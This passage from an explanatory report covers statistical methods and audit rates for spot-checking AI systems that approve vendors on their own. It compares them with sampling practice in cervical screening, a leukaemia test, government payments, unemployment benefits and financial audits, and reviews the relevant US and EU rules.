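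A second reviewer who checks the same files independently makes it possible to estimate how many wrong approvals were missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists developed it to count wild animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 wrong approvals in the 1,000 files, reviewer B finds 15, and 9 appear on both lists. A found 9 of B's 15, so A catches about 60% of wrong approvals. If A's 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20 wrong approvals. The reviewers found 18 between them, which leaves about 2 that neither found.

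Gadrich and Katriel, who write about manufacturing, estimate the defect rate when nobody can match one inspector's finds with the other's. Their method relies on how closely the two inspectors' counts rise and fall together from item to item, and it needs more items than the matching method for the same precision. A vendor team can record which files each reviewer rejected, so it can use the matching method.

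The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both trust the same forged audit report, they will miss the same wrong approvals, their lists will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low. The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as a call to the audit firm.

Sensitivity also depends on how much effort goes into each check, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick checks and fewer thorough ones. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

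With those figures, a 1% error rate and a budget of 900 lookups, checking 900 files with one lookup each gives a 94% chance of finding an error. Checking 300 files with three lookups each gives 76%, and 100 files with nine gives 63%. Quick checks do much better here, but only because the calculation ignores the effort of opening a file. If opening each file takes as much effort as five lookups, and the budget covers 100 thorough checks, thorough checks still give 63%, while quick ones give 53%. Vendor files take time to open and understand, which favours thorough checks. A quick check that always looks in the same place will also miss any error elsewhere in the file.

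### Is one more check worth its cost?

On average, a check saves the probability that it finds a wrong approval multiplied by the loss that the find prevents. One more check therefore pays for itself when:

p × s × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $150 in staff time, the average wrong approval costs the company $20,000, and s is 0.6. The break-even error rate is 150 / (0.6 × 20,000), or 1.25%. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves $120 on average, which is less than it costs. At 2%, it saves $240. The loss in the formula should include only what the company can still prevent, since a check made after the vendor has leaked data saves very little.

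The $20,000 is an average over many wrong approvals that do no harm and a few that do a lot, so rare disasters can make up most of it. If one wrong approval in 1,000 also led to a $20 million breach, the average loss would double to $40,000 and the break-even rate would halve to about 0.6%. With one such breach in 200 wrong approvals, the average would be $120,000 and the break-even rate 0.2%. A company with 20 wrong approvals a year would see such a breach about once in 50 years at the lower breach rate and once in 10 years at the higher one, so it can't work out from its own records which average is right.

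A vendor that belongs in the low tier shouldn't be able to cause a $20 million loss, which is another reason to check tier assignments as well as approvals.

Financial auditors face similarly uneven losses. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in accounts, as in vote counts, are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make standard statistical approximations very inaccurate. Auditors often respond by making each account's chance of selection proportional to its dollar value. A vendor's invoice doesn't show an equivalent figure, but a company could weight each vendor by the worst plausible loss, estimated, for example, from the number of customer records the vendor can access.

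The break-even calculation implies that checking only a sample is never the cheapest choice. The statistician W. Edwards Deming made this into a rule for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's quality-control newsletter *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part and k2 the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective part. If the defect rate is below k1/k2, inspecting nothing is cheapest, and if it is above, inspecting everything is cheapest. Each part has the same chance of being defective, so if inspecting one part saves money, inspecting every part does too.

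In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. A faulty circuit cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits were faulty, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

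At $150 a check, Deming's rule would require no checks of vendor approvals at an error rate of 1%, but 2,000 checks, costing $300,000, at 1.5%. The company would therefore need to know whether its error rate was above or below the break-even point. It can do this without estimating s, because p × s is the rate at which its checks find errors, and that rate breaks even at $150/$20,000, or 0.75%. But even 1,000 checks with ten confirmed errors give an interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which includes 0.75%.

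Deming's rule takes the defect rate from a control chart, a running record of inspection results that shows whether a process is stable. It also assumes that the factory tests the final product, so every defective part is eventually found. Vendor approval has no final test, and a new model or a reworded instruction can change the error rate overnight. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the process is under control. Michel Baudin's blog adds that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess because much of it is damage to the company's reputation.

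The rule also leaves out what a company learns from a check. By the case-by-case formula, 100 checks at a 1% error rate cost $15,000 and save $12,000, so they aren't worth doing. But suppose all 20 wrong approvals come from one misunderstanding, and finding one would lead staff to the other 19. Correcting all 20 is worth $400,000, and the reviewers have a 45% chance of finding one, so the expected saving is about $180,000 before the cost of tracking down the rest. If the errors are unrelated, the saving falls back to $12,000. The strongest economic case for checking a sample of low-risk approvals is therefore that it can expose shared causes. Most of that benefit comes from the first few hundred checks, which is why a sample can make sense when neither of Deming's extremes does.

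### Checking until the evidence is sufficient

A fixed sample of 300 is wasteful if the AI has a high error rate. At 10%, the first wrong approval would turn up after about ten checks on average. Reviewers would want to look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear.

Ordinary statistics don't allow a reviewer to look at the results after every check and choose when to stop. A 95% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong on one look, and repeated looks give the reviewer more chances to stop at a misleading moment. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who watches an ordinary test continuously is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

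Sequential methods limit the chance of a wrong conclusion however often the reviewers look at the results. One way to do this is to keep a running score, as if betting. Suppose the company wants to show that its error rate is below 3% and hopes it is about 0.5%. The score starts at 1. Each sound approval multiplies it by 0.995/0.97, or about 1.026, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.005/0.03, or one sixth. These multipliers are the probability of each result at a 0.5% error rate divided by its probability at 3%.

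If the true rate is 3%, the score stays the same on average, and at higher rates it tends to fall. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check the score after every approval, stop when it reaches 20, and state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%.

With no errors, this takes 118 checks. A fixed sample needs only 99, so being able to stop at any time adds 19 checks. However, a single error is enough to make the fixed sample fail, which would happen 39% of the time at a true rate of 0.5%. In the sequential version, one error only extends the audit to 190 checks. The sequential audit takes about 180 checks on average if the true rate is 0.5% and about 410 if it is 1%. If the true rate is above 3%, the score will probably never reach 20, so the company also needs to decide when to stop and treat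 the AI as unproven.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds on audits of election results to develop a fuller version for company accounts. It estimates what fraction of the total money a company has misstated. The method places a separate series of bets against every possible value of that fraction and rules out any value against which the bets have won too much. The remaining values form an interval that is valid at every point in the audit. The auditor stops when the interval is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide.

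Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated accounts with a mix of large and small transactions. Picking transactions with probability proportional to their value required far fewer checks than picking them uniformly. Basic uniform sampling required auditing every transaction to reach the target. Large transactions account for most of the money, so checking one reduces uncertainty about the overall error more than checking a small one.

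The method can also use an AI's guess about how wrong each transaction is. If the guesses are reliably accurate, the auditor can use them to choose which transactions to sample. If their quality is unknown, the method uses them as a correction and gradually stops using them if they don't match what the auditor finds. The final interval is valid either way, and bad guesses only make the audit longer. This is useful for vendor approvals because the approving AI's own confidence scores may be worthless for the errors that matter.

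Zhou and colleagues relax the rules further by letting the auditor use the results so far to choose which type of case to examine next. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. This is consistent with the 300 checks in the earlier calculation, which had a different purpose. An auditor who suspects a particular group of vendors can quickly show that the AI does badly on it, but cases chosen in this way don't measure the average error rate. Passing such an audit also proves little unless the auditor would have found a group on which the AI does badly if one existed.

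Audit results, as they accumulate, can also determine how many decisions the AI makes. In Deng's system for fraud decisions, the AI may act alone only on the kinds of payment for which recent audits show a low enough risk, and people handle the rest. In simulated audits on three sets of financial data, with no allowance for rising error rates, the system automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. People reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%, including audits of some automated decisions. A moderate audit rate saved the most work. With very little auditing, evidence built up slowly and more payments stayed with the analysts in the meantime, while heavy auditing eventually increased the total workload. A company that approves a few hundred vendors a year probably needs a higher audit rate than a bank needs for payments, because its evidence accumulates more slowly.

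## What audit rates are used, and what do the rules require?

No company, supervisor or standards body appears to have published an audit rate for vendors that an AI approves by itself. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends human oversight "in key decision points". Certa, which sells vendor-risk software, advises customers to review AI-supported decisions "on a regular cadence" and to ask whether high-risk vendors are labelled high-risk and low-risk ones avoid needless delay. Neither source specifies how many decisions to check.

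Spot-checking AI approvals of vendors may be too new to have a standard audit rate. Other fields have sampled cleared cases for decades, and a vendor team can start from their rates if it also considers why each field chose them.

### A checklist for auditors

The most specific public advice for internal auditors on auditing an AI vendor-review system is in *Building and Auditing an AI-Enabled Third Party Security Program*, an undated set of slides by Vinita Apte, who heads vendor and partner security at the financial technology company Circle. Apte tells auditors to find out which decisions the AI influences and which it makes, and to look more closely wherever it affects risk ratings, the approval of new vendors or the alerts that trigger an escalation.

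The checklist has four parts:

- **Accuracy:** the AI's output follows the organisation's own risk framework, people validate it, and they can detect and override errors.
- **Transparency:** an auditor can trace each conclusion to its source evidence.
- **Consistency:** the same input produces the same output.
- **Auditability:** the system keeps a complete record of how it reached each decision.

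Apte then runs a practice audit on the chain of agents described earlier. The first agent, which calculates inherent risk, "seems to unilaterally assign" it, and Apte asks whether a human check is missing. An analyst reviews the finished draft, but only after the rating has sent the vendor down either the path for low and medium risks or the path for high and critical risks. Apte also asks whether the evidence comes from reliable sources, whether the monitoring agent misses alerts, and whether anyone records manual overrides.

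These questions help an auditor find a missing safeguard, but they don't measure how well an existing one works. A company where someone validates one risk rating in 500 could truthfully say it has human validation. The slides give no audit rate.

### Cervical smears and a leukaemia test

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have a similar problem to companies that approve vendors. Most smears are negative, and a patient who wrongly receives a negative result has no reason to question it. US federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that their screeners called negative. The selection must include random smears and smears from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory can't report the result of a selected smear until it has re-examined it.

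New York State applies the 10% quota to each screener, according to a standard from its Wadsworth Center (2016), so a laboratory can't meet it by rechecking only its most reliable employee. The rechecked slides also count towards the reviewer's workload limit, which discourages rushing. For vendor approvals, the nearest equivalent would be a separate quota for each AI model or set of instructions in use.

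A random 10% recheck misses about nine in ten errors because nobody re-examines the other 90% of slides. Its main use is to reveal a screener or laboratory that makes many mistakes. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, describes a different use of reviewers' time. When the programme began in 1999, every Welsh laboratory already gave all its negative or inadequate slides a quick second look. The time per slide varied between laboratories, and the programme then standardised the practice. Experts had recommended spending 60 seconds on every slide rather than re-examining 10% at normal speed, because studies had found the quick look just as sensitive in preventing false negatives. If a full examination takes ten minutes, the two policies take the same amount of time.

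A person can't open a vendor file, understand it and review the whole decision in 60 seconds. But they could spend a minute on each request form, checking that the stated purpose fits the stated data. For 2,000 approvals a year, this would take about 33 hours, and it would help check the tier assignment, which matters most for low-risk vendors.

The US also allowed a machine to clear some smears by itself. The AutoPap Primary Screening System, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1998, scans each slide and scores how likely it is to be abnormal. According to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009), laboratories can report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, as negative without anyone looking at them. People screen the rest. The device also selects 15% of negative cases for a recheck, which is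 more than the federal minimum.

The 15% recheck seems to cover slides that a person has already screened, not the machine's own decisions. Beudamed, a website that reproduces FDA approvals, describes it as a "second manual review". Neither account describes routine checks of the quarter of slides that nobody sees. Confidence in those results apparently rested on studies of the device and limits on its use. The original approval capped the share of slides the device could clear and excluded any that the laboratory had marked as high risk. A vendor team could set similar limits on its AI, but it would still need to sample the automatic approvals, because it has no equivalent of the FDA's review.

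A leukaemia test at the Mayo Clinic has a more carefully justified audit rate. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson et al., 2025) describes a neural network that looks for cancer cells left after treatment. A technologist reviews every result but pays special attention to the cells the network flags. Cancer cells the network missed could be in any of the groups it labelled normal, so false negatives are harder to spot.

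The laboratory produces about 444 negative results every six months. Experts re-examine 84 of them, chosen at random, at a rate of 14 a month, and the laboratory investigates if more than one of the 84 is wrong. This is meant to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of negative results are correct. If 23 of the 444 were wrong, just over 5%, the chance of the sample including one or none of them would be less than 5%.

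The plan is much less likely to detect lower error rates. If four of the 444 results were wrong, about 1%, the sample would still pass about 84% of the time. A vendor team that cares about a 1% error rate therefore can't rely on copying the Mayo Clinic's 19% audit rate, but it can use the same method of choosing a tolerable error rate first and then calculating the sample size from it.

### Government payments and unemployment benefits

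US government agencies traditionally examined every voucher, the paperwork that supports a payment, before they paid it. The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* lets the head of an agency have staff examine a statistical sample instead if that saves money. The law sets no sampling rate, but it lets the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set a maximum amount for the vouchers that agencies may sample. It also protects officials who pay an unsampled voucher in good faith, as long as they and the agency try diligently to recover any wrong payment.

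The Defense Department's payment service asked for permission to sample contract payments of up to $500,000 when the limit for sampling was $2,500. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) describes an office in Ohio that handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. A computer system checked and paid about 35,000 of them automatically. A separate team examined about 1,500 vouchers a month and found at least one error in 13.4%, but it picked them by judgement and only from those that staff had processed by hand. Its results therefore couldn't show how often the automatic payments were wrong.

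Under the proposed plan, the team would examine every manually processed voucher of $500,000 or more and a statistical sample of the rest, including automatic payments. This would have raised the share of money reviewed from 6.5% to over 53%, but GAO still refused the plan. The payment service hadn't explained how it chose its earlier monthly samples, which ranged from 985 to 1,894 vouchers, and had counted only the first error on each voucher. The new sample size also seemed to depend on how many vouchers the team had time to examine instead of on an acceptable error rate. A vendor team would make the same mistake if it checked 5% of approvals because that was all two people had time for.

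GAO did accept sampling above its limit in *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, wanted to pay utility bills quickly and examine a sample afterwards. GAO had no objection in principle but asked GSA to modify the plan.

To decide whether sampling is worthwhile, GAO compares the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining a sample plus the expected losses from errors outside it. The earlier vendor example had 2,000 approvals, 20 of them wrong, with checks at $150 each and an average loss of $20,000 per wrong approval. Checking all of them would cost $300,000. Checking 100 would cost $15,000, but if reviewers recognise 60% of the wrong approvals they see, about 19.4 would remain, with expected losses of $388,000.

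On those figures, full checking costs $300,000, against $403,000 for the alternative. The $300,000 excludes eight wrong approvals that the same reviewers would still miss, which add $160,000 and bring the total to $460,000. GAO's comparison can therefore make full checking look cheaper when it isn't, if it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss.

For unemployment benefits, the US Department of Labor sets a fixed number of checks instead of a percentage. Each year, the ten smallest states sample 360 paid claims each and every other state samples 480, or about seven to nine a week. A sample of 480 estimates the error rate about equally well in a large state and a medium-sized one, even though the large state pays far more claims. If 10% of the 480 sampled payments were wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

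The Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that trained investigators reconstruct each sampled decision from facts they have verified. If a payment was wrong, they determine the cause, who was responsible, and what the claimant, the employer and the agency had done beforehand.

States also sample the unemployment claims they denied. The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes separate weekly samples of monetary denials, denials based on how the person left the job, and all other denials. A company that checks some refused vendors would similarly find errors that an audit of approvals would miss. Complaints would reveal some of these errors, but a busy team that is refused a survey tool might just pick another.

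### Money-laundering alerts and Meta's product reviews

Banks use software to search transactions for signs of money laundering, and some also let software close low-risk alerts. There appears to be no standard rate for rechecking those closures. In a related practice called below-threshold testing, investigators examine a sample of transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert.

In the US Justice Department's 2018 case against U.S. Bank, the bank had limited the number of alerts partly to suit its staffing. When it tested activity below the alert threshold, between 30% and 80% of the cases that investigators examined led to a suspicious activity report. The bank then stopped the tests instead of raising more alerts. People who must deal with every error they find have a reason to look for fewer, so the team that handles vendor escalations probably shouldn't choose its own audit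 rate.

Meta's reviews of new features resemble vendor approval more closely because the people who want the approval also supply the facts. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that, according to internal documents, the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

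Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing those that people didn't assess, but NPR's report gives no audit rate. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, such as risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An audit that assumes the questionnaire answers are true would miss those risks too.

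IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* reports an interview in which Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and people handle any issue that the software flags or the rules don't cover. This distinction matters for auditing because a fixed rule needs far fewer tests than a model's judgement.

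### The rates compared

Financial auditors also use small samples to test a company's internal controls, such as a manager's approval of each payment. When a person performs a control many times a day, audit firms commonly test 25 to 60 instances. This range is a professional convention, and the exact number depends on the risk and on how much the auditor relies on the control.

| Field | Cases people check | Number or share | Selection | Reason for the number |
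|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendor approval | Varies | No published rate | Not standardised | None published |
| US cervical smears | Negatives from human screeners | At least 10% | Random and higher-risk patients | Legal minimum |
| AutoPap | Negatives, apparently after one human screening | 15% | Device selects | Exceeds the legal minimum |
| Welsh cervical smears | All negative or inadequate slides | 100%, with 60 seconds each recommended | Everything | As sensitive as a slower 10% check |
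| Mayo Clinic leukaemia test | Negatives from AI and a technologist | 84 of about 444 | Random | 95% confidence that at least 95% are right |
| US payment vouchers | Vouchers up to a dollar limit | No fixed rate | Statistical sample | Savings must exceed added losses |
| US unemployment benefits | Paid claims | 360 or 480 a year per state | Random, weekly | Estimate of each state's error rate |
| Financial controls | Uses of a frequent manual control | Commonly 25 to 60 | Across the audit period | Whether the auditor can rely on the control |
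| Money-laundering alerts | Closed alerts or cases below the threshold | No standard rate | Often near the threshold | Whether the software misses suspicious cases |
| Meta product reviews | Automated decisions | Not published | Not published | Not published |

These rates and sample sizes would give a vendor team very different chances of finding a wrong approval. For the company with 20 wrong approvals among 2,000, assuming its reviewers recognise every error, the 10% rule for smears would mean 200 checks and an 88% chance of finding at least one. A benefit-style sample of 480 would raise the chance above 99%, while 25 checks would give a 22% chance and 60 checks would give 46%.

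An auditor who checks 60 items and finds no errors can say only that the error rate is probably below 5%. That can be enough for a financial auditor, who also examines the accounts directly, but a company that approves vendors automatically may have no other check.

A percentage also works badly for a small company, as the earlier comparison of three companies showed. A fixed number, like the one used in the benefit audits, is a better model, although 480 is too many for a company that approves only 200 vendors a year.

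Vendor teams can adopt these programs' selection rules and methods of investigation more easily than their audit rates. The smear rule adds higher-risk patients to the random sample, and the benefit audits verify facts outside the file. Vendor teams of any size can do both. They also need to draw the sample from decisions that no person reviewed, because the Defense Department's team didn't cover the cases that a machine had cleared by itself, and apparently AutoPap's recheck didn't either.

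### The rules in late 2026

No major US or EU rule on third-party risk, AI or data protection sets an audit rate for automatic vendor approvals. Several require companies to control how they choose vendors, and some give companies a reason to keep a record of their checks.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the main guidance for US banks on third-party relationships in June 2023. The agencies ask banks to investigate a vendor before signing a contract and to match their scrutiny to the risk. They also recommend periodic independent reviews of the whole process. The guidance doesn't have the force of law and sets no audit rate, so a bank can examine low-risk vendors lightly. Its examiners could still ask how it knows those vendors are low-risk.

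The same three agencies also have guidance on model risk, which is the risk of relying on a faulty mathematical model. Bodkin and colleagues report that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The revision therefore sets no audit rate for a bank that uses a large language model to approve vendors. The third-party guidance still covers the bank's choice of vendors, whatever tool it uses.

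Bodkin and colleagues also discuss ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Auditors certify organisations against it by checking whether management processes exist, so a vendor team could not use a certificate to work out how many approvals to check.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their suppliers of information and communication technology. Before signing a contract, a firm must assess the risks, investigate the supplier and determine whether the service supports a critical or important function. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, and its management body has final responsibility for technology risk.

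DORA also requires firms to decide in advance, based on risk, how often they will audit their technology suppliers, but it sets no rate for checking their own approvals of those suppliers. A survey tool in the lowest tier could still fall under DORA, because the rules aren't limited to critical suppliers.

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems used for listed high-risk purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Approving a company as a vendor is not on the list, but approving an individual might be covered. The employment category includes systems that recruit or select people, and its title mentions "access to self-employment", so it might cover an AI that chooses between freelancers. The credit category could also cover a system that evaluates a sole trader's creditworthiness.

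Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 does not clearly specify how well they must understand the system. Article 14 sets no general audit rate. Its one numerical rule covers remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This amounts to a 100% review rate with two reviewers, but the rule does not apply to vendor approval.

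Sole traders also have rights under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects individuals but not companies. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a small order might not be significant enough, but losing access to a large customer or platform could be. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent justifies such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

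A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on the AI's result. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A similar argument might apply to an AI recommendation that a vendor reviewer almost always accepts.

Article 22 sets no audit rate either, and the appeals it allows would mostly concern wrong refusals, not wrong approvals.

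### Why a single test is enough for some software

Auditors sometimes test an automated control only once, because unchanged software applies a rule the same way every time, while a person might forget it. This is known as a "test of one". Suppose a payment system blocks any invoice above $10,000 that lacks a manager's approval. The auditor submits an unapproved invoice for $10,001 and checks whether the system blocks it. If the rule has several branches, the auditor tests each one.

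Under the international auditing standard ISA 330, an auditor can expect an automated control to work consistently unless someone changes the program or the data tables it uses, so more tests may add little. The US standard AS 2201 goes further and lets auditors rely on an earlier test in later years if they confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the company controls access to its programs and any changes to them.

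GAO applied similar reasoning to travel expenses at the Interior Department. According to GAO's *Financial Management* (1996), the department's electronic checks counted as controls before payment, so the department didn't need special approval to validate travel vouchers after payment. GAO assumed that the checks existed and worked as intended.

A language model that judges vendors doesn't meet these conditions. It may give different answers to the same file, because many systems choose words partly at random and web searches return different pages on different days. If it reaches the right verdict on a particular file 90% of the time, it has only a 59% chance of getting that file right five times in a row. Apte's question about repeated runs tests for this instability.

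Even perfectly repeatable answers wouldn't be enough, because an AI that always mistakes Type 1 reports for Type 2 reports would pass every consistency test. A few tests can cover every case that matters for the invoice rule, which depends on an amount and an approval. But each vendor file contains pages of new text, so a correct verdict on one file is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

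A supplier's update or a reworded instruction may also change the AI's behaviour without the company noticing. An auditor could rely on last year's test of the invoice rule after confirming that nobody had edited it. To rely on an earlier test of the AI, the auditor would need the company to have recorded the exact model version and instructions, and evidence from before a change might no longer apply.

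The Mayo Clinic laboratory uses both kinds of check. At the start of each shift, it runs a prepared file through the system and compares the output with a stored reference, which quickly shows whether the software is working as expected. It also has experts re-examine 84 negative results every six months. One of its validation samples shows why the second check is needed. The sample came from a patient with mantle cell lymphoma, but the developers had trained the network on a different cancer, chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. The network labelled about 400,000 of some 419,000 abnormal cells as normal. The test file wouldn't reveal that weakness, because the software was working as its developers had built it.

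A vendor team can divide its own system in the same way. After each change, it can test the fixed parts once, such as the table that turns scores into a risk level or the rule that rejects an expired certificate. It needs to keep sampling how the AI reads documents and chooses a data class. If Sherman's description is accurate, much of Meta's system would count as fixed rules, but product teams' questionnaire answers would still need checking.

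## Why can a random sample miss a systematic bias, and which cases should be added?

Some vendors sell a product that another company runs. For example, a reseller might offer the design team a survey tool under its own brand while another company runs the servers and stores the answers. The reseller's certificates and privacy policy are then poor evidence of how well the other company protects the data.

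Suppose 60 of a company's 2,000 automatic approvals in a year are for resellers. The AI reads each reseller's own documents and never looks for the company behind the product. In 48 cases that company would have passed, but the other 12 approvals are wrong. If the AI makes no other mistakes, it is wrong about one reseller in five, but its overall error rate is only 0.6%.

A random sample of 100 approvals contains three resellers on average. Even if reviewers recognise every wrong approval they see, they have only a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 12 wrong approvals. The chance of finding exactly one is 34%, and the chance of finding two or more is 12%. One wrong approval in 100 files looks like an isolated mistake, especially if the sample also contains two resellers that the AI approved correctly.

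A larger random sample could help, but it would take a lot of reviewing. Reviewers would need to check about 680 approvals to have a 95% chance of finding two wrongly approved resellers, which might prompt someone to ask what the two have in common.

### A low average with a bad group inside it

A test of AI research on stock market listings produced a similar pattern. *DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models with web search whether anyone had formally announced, by the end of 2020, that a particular security would leave a stock exchange. A record was positive if there had been such an announcement.

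They then used a simple statistical model to decide which of the AI's answers to accept without human review. The model predicted errors from signs such as the AI's stated confidence and the number of sources it cited. The researchers set the cut-off on 300 records so that at most 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, then applied it to another 300.

| AI model | Answers accepted | Share wrong | Accepted answers on positive records | Share wrong |
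|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 177 | 6.8% | 17 | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 197 | 2.5% | 9 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83 | 1.2% | 2 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 218 | 3.7% | 18 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 106 | 2.8% | 3 | 66.7% |

Converted to counts, these percentages mean that 49 of the 781 accepted answers concerned positive records, and those 49 included 28 of the 29 wrong answers.

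Positive records were harder to get right because the AI also had to give the exact date of the announcement and the broad reason for it, whereas a plain "no" was enough for the rest. The counts are also small, and all five models worked on the same records, so the true rates could be quite different. Still, four of the five models met the 5% target overall while getting about half or more of their accepted positives wrong.

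Vendor approvals probably have a similar mix. Most low-risk requests are easy, so the average error rate mainly reflects those. Yao and colleagues recommend that a company limit the overall error rate among accepted answers and set a minimum share of real events the system must find. A vendor team could similarly set one maximum error rate for all approvals and another for each group it cares about.

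### Sampling resellers separately

To learn the error rate for resellers, the company has to check more of them than a random sample would include. It can do this with stratified sampling, which means dividing the approvals into groups (strata) and drawing a random sample from each. The table shows what the company could learn from 100 checks, depending on how many are of resellers, again assuming that reviewers recognise every error. The last column applies the rule of three to the other vendors.

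| Resellers checked | Other vendors checked | Wrong resellers found on average | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least two | 95% upper limit on errors among other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 (random sample) | About 97 | 0.6 | 46% | 12% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 91% | 65% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 99.6% | 96% | 3.8% |
| 40 | 60 | 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5.0% |

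If 40 of the 100 checks go to resellers, reviewers should find about eight of the 12 wrong approvals, which is clearly a pattern, but the company learns less about its other vendors. Twenty reseller checks look like a better compromise here, since they are very likely to expose the pattern and leave 80 checks for other vendors. Forty checks would give a more precise error rate for resellers, which matters if the company is deciding whether the AI should keep approving them.

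The company can't report eight errors in 100 checks as an 8% error rate, because it checked two thirds of the resellers and only about 3% of the other vendors. To correct for this, it gives each checked approval a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. A reseller's chance was 40/60, so its weight is 1.5. Another vendor's chance was 60/1,940, so its weight is about 32. If reviewers find eight wrong resellers and no other errors:

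estimated wrong approvals = 8 × 1.5 + 0 × 32 = 12

Dividing 12 by 2,000 gives the correct overall rate of 0.6%. One sample could find seven or nine wrongly approved resellers instead, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average across all possible samples. This is because each wrongly approved reseller has a two-in-three chance of being sampled and counts as 1.5 when it is, so it contributes one on average.

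When a group has a large weight, a single error in it can change the estimate sharply. If reviewers also found one wrong approval among the 60 other vendors, it would add 32 to the estimated total of wrong approvals and raise the overall rate from 0.6% to 2.2%. The company should therefore report each group's error rate, with its interval, next to the weighted average.

Financial auditors also sample by group. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US board that oversees company auditors, notes that dividing items into similar groups may reduce the sample an auditor needs. It also tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. A vendor team could likewise review every approval in a small, unusually high-stakes group, such as the few low-tier vendors whose product can log in to company accounts, and give each of those approvals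 a weight of 1.

Stratified sampling works only if the company can tell which vendors are resellers before anyone reviews the files. The request form could ask who operates the product, or a program could compare the vendor's name with the company named in the privacy policy. Letting the approving AI label the resellers would be risky, because it might miss the same ones it wrongly approves.

### Choosing edge cases

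The company may not know that resellers are a problem, or may have another problem nobody has thought of. It can still do extra checks on edge cases, where the AI's rules or experience fit poorly.

Approvals just below a tier threshold are an obvious choice to add because a small mistake can change the outcome. On United Nations University's scale, the survey tool that stores home addresses had an impact score of 0.375, and medium impact starts at 0.40. If the requester had rated the effect of an outage at 0.15 instead of 0.10, the tool would have been rated medium impact. The same mistake wouldn't change the level of a tool that scores 0.1.

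Approvals based on thin evidence also deserve extra checks. Signs include a failed search, a missing document, or a file where every favourable fact comes from the vendor's own website. The company can usually find these signs in the AI's log without opening the file. However, small vendors often have thin files, so a team that uses this criterion will check them more often than large ones.

New types of vendor are also worth adding, because whoever wrote the AI's instructions may not have considered them. The company could check the first ten approvals of each new type. If one in five approvals of a type is wrong, those ten checks have an 89% chance of including at least one error.

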